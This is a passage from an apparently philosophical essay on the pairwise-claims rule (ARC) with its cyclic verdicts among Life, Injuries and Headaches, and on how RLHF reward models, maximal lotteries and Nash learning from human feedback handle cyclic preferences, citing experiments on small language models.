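Path independence does not require a complete, transitive ranking. As Kretz and Puppe explain, it is equivalent to contraction consistency together with the Aizerman condition, under which removing options the agent would not choose never makes a new option choosable. An agent satisfies both if it has several rankings and permits every option that comes top in at least one of them. For example, it might rank options by the strength of their claims and also by their totals. It would then permit Life and Headaches from the full menu, and searching the menu in parts would give the same answer. The example shows that an agent without a single ranking can still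 divide up a search, though no defender of ARC would want to permit both options. ARC's difficulty comes from violating contraction consistency.

The following points about search, large menus and lifelong policies are inferences from ARC's definition, not results taken from Voorhoeve or Mann.

Under ARC, discarding losing options early can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one committee screens Injuries and Headaches, and another puts forward Life. The first committee correctly sends Headaches to the final, which eliminates Injuries, the best option on the full menu. Headaches then loses to Life. An official who instead drops Life at the start because it is sure to lose would wrongly choose Headaches.

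Step-by-step improvement also becomes unreliable. Usually, an agent compares its current option with a few similar ones, moves to the best of them and repeats until no move is an improvement. If each option has a fixed score and there are finitely many options, the process has to stop, because every move raises the score. But an agent that follows ARC's pairwise verdicts can go from Life to Injuries to Headaches and back to Life for ever.

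The agent could instead apply ARC to its current option and all its neighbours together. Suppose Injuries is next to both Life and Headaches, which are not next to each other. An agent that starts at Life moves to Injuries and stays there, because it can then see all three options and ARC recommends Injuries from among them. An agent that starts at Headaches can compare it only with Injuries, and stays where it is. Ordinary searches get stuck too, and the standard remedy is to start from several places and keep the result with the highest score. Here that remedy wrongly picks Headaches, because the agent there has recorded a score of 100,000 and the agent at Injuries has recorded 1,000.

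Sampling has a similar problem. Suppose there are 1,000 programmes and the official examines 100 at random. With a fixed ranking, she has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten best. Under ARC, if only one programme would save a life, she has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Her bar for which claims count is then too low, and she may choose a programme that scores 0 on the full menu. In the simple cases, her bar may let in claims that should not count but never excludes sampled claims that should, because a sample can never contain a stronger claim than the full menu does.

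The official can solve all these problems if she can find the strongest claim separately. Each committee first reports the strongest claim on its part of the menu. The official takes the strongest of these, works out the bar and sends it back to the committees. Each committee then reports the option with the largest total of claims that reach the bar. With the bar fixed, every option has a fixed score, so the committees can compare options in any order. But the first round has to cover the whole menu. Missing an ordinary programme does little harm, but missing the one with the strongest claim can change the scores of all the others.

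### How the bar moves on large menus

Adding an option to a menu can raise the strength a claim needs in order to count, but ordinarily cannot lower it, because the strongest claim already there remains. The exception is a new option that satisfies competing claims together, since those claims then no longer compete. If a new option would both save the dying person and cure the headaches, the headache claims no longer have to be close in strength to the claim to life.

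The bar tends to be high on large menus because they are more likely to include someone whose life is at stake. If each programme has an independent 1 percent chance of including such a person, the chance that at least one programme does is about 10 percent on a menu of ten, 63 percent on a menu of 100, and over 99.99 percent on a menu of 1,000.

If every menu contains the same strongest claim, that claim fixes the bar and ARC becomes a single ranking. For example, if the official can always save someone from death, the bar is always 1 and the scores are always 1,000 for Injuries, 100 for Life and 0 for Headaches. She can use the same scores for every choice, divide up her searches and discard losers, provided she keeps the bar at 1. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent might face any finite menu, and she never faces {Injuries, Headaches}, the menu on which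 ARC violates the weak axiom.

Whether ARC maximizes a fixed function depends partly on the agent's circumstances. A national health service that can always save another life would behave as if it had a ranking, while a school nurse who sometimes has only minor ailments to treat would not. The health service's ranking would work much like the fixed threshold that Liao and Lim propose, except that the strongest available claim would determine the threshold, not a list of basic human needs. Many options could tie at 0, such as curing a million headaches and curing half of them, so the service would also need a rule against choosing Pareto-dominated options.

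### One policy for all time

An agent could go further and avoid changing menus altogether by choosing a single policy for its whole existence, specifying what to do in every situation it might meet. Border mentions economic models in which a person chooses one contingent plan for life, and remarks that an observer could infer almost nothing from that one choice. Contraction consistency compares choices from different menus, so an agent that chooses only once cannot violate it. If the agent also keeps to its policy, options that expire along the way cannot lead it to a dominated outcome.

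This keeps the agent consistent, but it makes the ambiguity about claims as severe as possible. On a menu of lifelong policies, almost everyone could end up at a great many levels of well-being, because the agent would neglect a given person completely under some policies and devote everything to her under others. Applying ARC requires knowing how much each policy does for her, and this depends on which of the other policies one compares it with.

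If each person's claim is measured from the worst policy for her, ARC recommends curing a million headaches instead of saving one person. The same thing happened when Mann added an option in which nearly everyone dies, and a menu of all possible policies already contains such options.

Measuring harm from the best policy for each person, as Brown does, avoids the trouble in Mann's case but not here. Suppose that for each person there is a policy that would raise her to a level of 200 by giving her everything. One ordinary policy leaves x in full health, at 100, and a million others with headaches, at 99.9. A second lets x die and cures the headaches. Measured from 200, the harms are:

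Save x: 100 + 1,000,000 × 100.1 = 100,100,100

Cure the headaches: 200 + 1,000,000 × 100 = 100,000,200

Every harm is large enough to be relevant, so the rule picks the smaller total and lets x die. The remaining proposal was to divide each person's gain into steps between neighbouring levels. With so many policies, the steps would be tiny. If they were all the same size, every step would count and ARC would again add up everyone's well-being.

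On each of these definitions, ARC gives the same verdict as utilitarianism in the case that was supposed to separate them, so the agent becomes consistent by giving up the judgment about headaches.

Although pairwise relevance avoids the problem of where to measure from, a menu of a million policies contains about 500 billion pairs, and the verdicts on them may still form cycles. The agent could leave out policies that nobody would seriously consider, but it would then need to justify where it drew the line, since the line would help determine how strong everyone's claims are.

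### Rescaling interests instead of dropping them

Like ARC, the rule that Peitler and Schlag (2024) develop from axioms in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives scores that depend on the menu. It is meant for a planner who has to combine the preferences of several people. The planner's ranking may differ between menus, subject to five conditions.

- *Rationality.* On each menu, the planner ranks all lotteries over the options, in a way that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
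- *Strong Pareto.* An option that is at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high, and it ranks higher if it is also better for someone.
- *Anonymity.* Exchanging preferences between people makes no difference.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* People's preferences about options outside the menu make no difference. This is Arrow's condition, which is distinct from the one that Hausman discusses under the same name.
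- *Menu independence of comparable alternatives.* Removing an option does not change the ranking of the rest if each person is indifferent between that option and some lottery over those that remain.

Peitler and Schlag prove that, for n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options, exactly one rule satisfies all five. This rule, which they call menu-contingent utilitarianism, rescales each person's utility so that her worst option on the menu counts as 0 and her best as 1, and then adds up the results for each option. Someone who is indifferent among all the options on the menu adds 0 to each total.

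The rule gives a result for Life, Injuries and Headaches that ARC's supporters would reject. Each person affected has only two possible levels, so relieving a headache and saving a life each count as 1. Life therefore scores 1, Injuries 100 and Headaches 1,000,000. There is no cycle, but relieving just two headaches would outweigh saving a life.

Menu-contingent utilitarianism and ARC depend on the menu in different ways. Menu-contingent utilitarianism weights a person's gain according to how much better or worse off she herself could have been, and the weight is never zero because strong Pareto requires every gain to count. ARC leaves the strength of a claim unchanged, but counts or drops the claim depending on how much other people have at stake. When Life is available, ARC therefore gives curing a million headaches and curing half of them the same score, which violates strong Pareto.

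An option that nobody would choose can reverse a choice under menu-contingent utilitarianism. Suppose the planner can either save x from death or cure 500 people's headaches, and utility is proportional to well-being. Curing the headaches wins by 500 to 1. Now add an option under which x and all 500 sufferers die. A headache is now only a thousandth of each sufferer's range, so saving x scores 1 + 500 × 0.999 = 500.5, against 500 for curing the headaches, and the planner saves x. With the new option, everyone's well-being ranges from 0 to 100, so the rule ranks options by total well-being.

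This rule is also harder to search with than ARC. The planner has to find each person's best and worst options before she can score anything, while in the simple cases ARC requires her to find only the strongest claim. A sample that misses one option could give many people the wrong weights.

Peitler and Schlag think the rule suits bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve. For public policy they propose a second rule, which sets each person's scale by all the options possible in the setting, including those not on the current menu. Policymakers often decide on one proposal at a time, and a fixed scale keeps those decisions consistent. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could choose the context to suit each case could justify almost any decision.

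A defender of ARC could likewise set the bar by the strongest claim that could arise in the setting, even if nobody has that claim today. That would give ARC a fixed score for each option and make piecemeal search reliable. But if the setting includes threats to life, the bar would stay at 1, and preventing a single sprain would take priority over curing a million headaches even when nobody's life was in danger.

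## What happens when a system is trained on cyclic preferences?

Developers already train language models on pairwise verdicts. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the picks form a cycle, no set of scores can match them all, just as no single ranking can match all three verdicts on Life, Injuries and Headaches.

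### One score for each answer

The usual reward model, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 73 percent of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

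Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, scores can match every majority verdict on a set of answers if and only if those verdicts contain no cycle. If three equal groups rank answers A, B and C as the three people in Muñoz's snack example do, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

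On this symmetric cycle, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual average. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of its comparisons with C, so it averages one half, as do B and C. Equal scores meet this condition because they predict an even split for every pair, even though one answer in each pair actually wins two thirds of the comparisons.

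Halpern and colleagues give the general result that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance of beating an alternative drawn at random. If the picks follow ARC's pairwise verdicts, Life, Injuries and Headaches each win one comparison and lose one, so they tie.

Adding a second wording of one answer breaks this tie. Suppose the pool contains two wordings of the recommendation to save the life, and people are indifferent between them. Injuries now wins two of its three comparisons. Each version of Life wins one and ties one, and Headaches wins only one, so Injuries gets the highest score. Two wordings of Injuries would put Headaches on top, and two wordings of Headaches would put Life on top. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common in practice, because a language model can phrase the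 same answer in many ways.

The next stage of training magnifies small differences in score. In the idealized case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly the developer favors high scores. If β is 50 and two answers start out equally likely, one that scores 0.1 higher becomes about 148 times as likely as the other.

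In a small experiment reported in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour from red, green and blue. They trained it with RLHF on 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population whose preferences formed a symmetric cycle. After training, the model named green every time, although the population did not favour any colour overall.

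A second population in the same study shows that choices can depend on the menu even when scores are fixed. Two people in five ranked red first, green second and blue last. The other three ranked blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the others three to two, but red has the most pairwise wins overall, with 7 against 6 for blue and 2 for green, so RLHF produced a model that nearly always said red. When the researchers left green out of the training data, the resulting model nearly always said blue. Including green therefore changed the choice between red and blue, even though the model almost never says green, just as including Life changes the choice between Injuries and Headaches under ARC. Here the developer sets the menu by choosing the training data, and the scores are fixed only after training.

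### A policy that nothing beats on average

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing the single score with a preference model that takes two answers at once and estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each possible answer, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and the preferred answer wins.

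A policy of this kind always exists if the system may randomize. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. On the menu with Mixed, for example, it would choose Mixed, as would Mann's rule but not ARC. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the policy has to randomize exactly when no answer beats all the others.

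In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to reach the same target, which they call a minimax winner. Because the game is symmetric, a system can play against itself. It produces several answers, compares them and rewards each answer by its share of wins.

A policy might choose Life 80 percent of the time and Injuries and Headaches 10 percent each. If a tie counts as half a win, Life wins 50 percent of its comparisons against this policy, Injuries 85 percent and Headaches 15 percent. The update multiplies each probability by e raised to the win rate (or to some multiple of it) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Using the win rate itself, the new probabilities are about 79 percent for Life, 14 percent for Injuries and 7 percent for Headaches. Once Injuries becomes common, Headaches starts winning,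 and once Headaches becomes common, Life does.

This endless cycling defeats step-by-step improvement, but it is useful here because, as Swamy and colleagues prove, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches the equilibrium. The most recent policy may still be far from it, which is a problem for a developer who wants to release a single model. Munos and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the latest policy in their method converges, but to the equilibrium of a game that also penalizes straying from the original model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a similar result for more realistic policies, adds a technique to stabilize training and applies it to language models.

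### Life, Injuries and Headaches as a game

Two players each choose a programme without seeing the other's choice. If only wins count, the winner of the pairwise verdict gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Let l, i and h be the probabilities that a policy gives to Life, Injuries and Headaches. Its average gain is:

- against Life: i − h
- against Injuries: h − l
- against Headaches: l − i

These three gains add up to zero, so if none is negative, all must be zero. Then l = i = h, and the policy chooses each programme with probability 1/3.

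Now let the winner gain the margin of the verdict, which is 900 for Injuries over Life, 99,000 for Headaches over Injuries and 100 for Life over Headaches. The average gains become:

- against Life: 900i − 100h
- against Injuries: 99,000h − 900l
- against Headaches: 100l − 99,000i

The policy has to use all three programmes, because a mixture of only two would lose on average to the stronger of the two. Against a copy of itself, it must break even. If none of the three gains is negative, each must therefore be zero. The first equation gives h = 9i and the third gives l = 990i. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 1,000i = 1, and the solution is:

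| Programme | Only wins count | Margins count |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.333 | 0.990 |
| Injuries | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| Headaches | 0.333 | 0.009 |

Neither column matches the judgment that Injuries should be chosen. When only wins count, the system cures headaches instead of saving a life in one of every three decisions. When margins count, it treats the injuries in only one of every thousand. So a system can optimize over a cycle without doing what a defender of ARC wants.

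The second column is also odd because each programme's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Life's 0.99 therefore depends on the margin between Headaches and Injuries. With 50,000 headaches instead of a million, that margin falls to 4,000, and the probabilities become 0.8 for Life, 0.02 for Injuries and 0.18 for Headaches. Increasing the number of headaches from 50,000 to a million thus makes the system twenty times less likely to cure them.

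A designer could make the policy choose Injuries 99 percent of the time by counting Life's victory over Headaches as 10,000,000 instead of 100. This would build in Mann's view that losing to a claim one cannot answer is the worst kind of defeat. But the designer would be choosing the number to produce the desired verdict, and Mann's rule selects Injuries without a lottery.

In ordinary Nash learning, payoffs depend on how many people prefer each answer, not on the strength of anyone's claims. If everyone who supplied comparisons followed ARC, they would agree on every pair, and the preference model would learn only which option wins. The equilibrium would then give each programme a one-third chance.

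The lottery at least avoids plain waste. Adding Life-minus, which is Life with a needless headache, changes neither column, because Life-minus loses on average to both policies. The lottery can also exclude options that the Schwartz set keeps. If treating 200 people, including the original hundred, is also on the menu, the wins-only lottery assigns Injuries zero probability and gives Life, Headaches and treating 200 a one-third chance each.

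### What the experiments found

The experiments designed around cycles match the theory closely. In the colour study, after self-play, Gemma named each colour about a third of the time on the cyclic population. In the population where blue beat both other colours, it almost always named blue, with or without green in the data. Swamy and colleagues tested three options with several mixtures of three groups. Self-play came very close to the exact equilibrium, while a system using a reward model typically chose a single option.

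In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained on a cyclic preference about where it should stop. Each position lost to any position in the eighth of a circle just ahead of it, and within each slice, positions farther from the centre won. Under this preference, no direction beats all the others. Over the course of training, the robot moved in full circles at a distance from the centre, covering all directions about equally. These experiments did not involve language models.

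Gains on ordinary language tasks are harder to attribute to the handling of cycles. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize texts from the TL;DR dataset and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. PaLM 2 preferred their best Nash-trained model to the RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time, but preferred the model trained by plain self-play to the RLHF model only 48.9 percent of the time. The methods relied on different learned models of human preference, and Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method was superior.

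Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tried to keep the advantages of both approaches. Their preference model gives each answer a score and a position vector. The difference between two scores expresses an overall ranking, and the relation between the two positions can express a cycle. For example, three answers can sit at equal distances around a circle, with each beating the next one clockwise. A fourth answer that beats all three has no suitable place on the circle, but the model can represent it by giving it a high enough score.

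On artificial data with exactly this structure, the combined model learned faster and more accurately than one that used positions alone. The researchers then trained preference models on a standard dataset, starting from two language models, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model must pick the best of several answers.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
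|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Positions only (better of two versions) | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Score and position (better of two versions) | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains over Bradley–Terry are 1.7 and 0.85 percentage points. Language models trained with the new method also did better in conversation tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the full method had a win rate of 46.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for self-play with a Bradley–Terry model. Part of that difference comes from a new training schedule, which emphasizes the ranking early and lets the cyclic part catch up later.

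A model with more ways to fit the data may predict better even if people's preferences are transitive, so better prediction doesn't show that the benchmark questions contain cycles. The positions should average to zero if they represent only cycles, but Huang and colleagues report that in one trained model they did not, which suggests that they also represented part of the ordinary ranking.

### How common cycles are

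Liu and colleagues estimate that with three answers, about 6 percent of the possible ways of dividing people among the six rankings produce a cycle. Their simulation treats every division as equally likely, so the figure does not measure how often real annotators produce cycles. They also prove that as the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1. But that cycle could be among poor answers, where it would not affect which answer is best.

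Their other result is more troubling for reward models. With a fixed number of annotators, the chance that one answer beats all the others approaches zero as answers are added. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. The proof covers populations that tend to favour some answers, but it assumes a limit on how much they favour any one. That assumption is reasonable for a question of taste with many good replies, but not for an arithmetic problem, where nearly everyone will prefer the one correct answer to any wrong one. Halpern and colleagues likewise note that single-score methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

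Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur outside simulations. Whether individuals have cyclic preferences is less settled. Swamy and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work as evidence that they do, while Munos and colleagues describe the question as a long-standing one in research. Even if no individual has cyclic preferences, pooling people with consistent but different rankings can produce a cycle in the training data.

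Language models' own choices can also form cycles, which matters because developers often use one model to judge another's answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation that resembles pooling. When a model compares the same items repeatedly, its choices may reflect several rankings, and averaging those choices can produce a cycle even though no single ranking contains one.

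If cycles come from pooling, they also depend on whom the developer pools. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses maximal lotteries to rank AI models and shows how sensitive these lotteries are to changes in the population. In its illustration, one model beats both rivals in the English part of the data and gets all the probability, but in a population with a three-way cycle, all three models share the probability.

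### Disagreement between people and a rule held by one person

Most of this research attributes cycles to disagreement or noise. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that each person has a consistent ranking, because they think a system could not be aligned with someone whose preferences were cyclic. Someone who follows ARC has cyclic preferences when she chooses between two options at a time, yet her choice from the full menu is definite.

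This difference undermines the main argument for randomizing. When three equal groups disagree about colours, naming each colour a third of the time gives every group its favourite equally often. Munos and colleagues add that a slight change in the groups' sizes changes the lottery only slightly, but can make the RLHF model switch abruptly from one answer to another. A person who follows ARC has no such groups to treat equally, and she rejects two of the three outcomes in a lottery among Life, Injuries and Headaches.

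The lottery can also be defended on welfare grounds. Halpern and colleagues describe a result on how far a policy can fall short of the highest achievable average utility when the developer sees only anonymous pairwise choices. As those choices reflect differences in utility more sharply, the worst case for standard reward learning becomes at least about twice as bad as the worst case for Nash learning, and no other method can improve on Nash learning's worst case by much. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning if the goal is average utility, but ARC's defenders reject that goal in the cases that produce their cycle.

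None of the experiments above trained a system on a pairwise-claims rule. Their data concerned colours, summaries, a robot's position and the general quality of answers, so they give no direct evidence of how well a system would learn ARC.

Mathematically, ARC seems to need neither a lottery nor a new kind of preference model. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, and the prompt can list the available options. A person who follows ARC will prefer "treat the injuries" to "cure the headaches" when the prompt also lists Life, and the reverse when it does not. Since her preferences are transitive for each prompt, a reward model could in principle represent them all. The cycle appears only if the developer pools comparisons from different menus as though they had the same prompt.

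Such training would require people to compare two answers while considering options that neither answer recommends. The developer would also need prompts that differ only in whether an option like Life is available. Without them, a reward model could fit the data well by giving "cure the headaches" one fixed score, which would be wrong either when Life is available or when it isn't.
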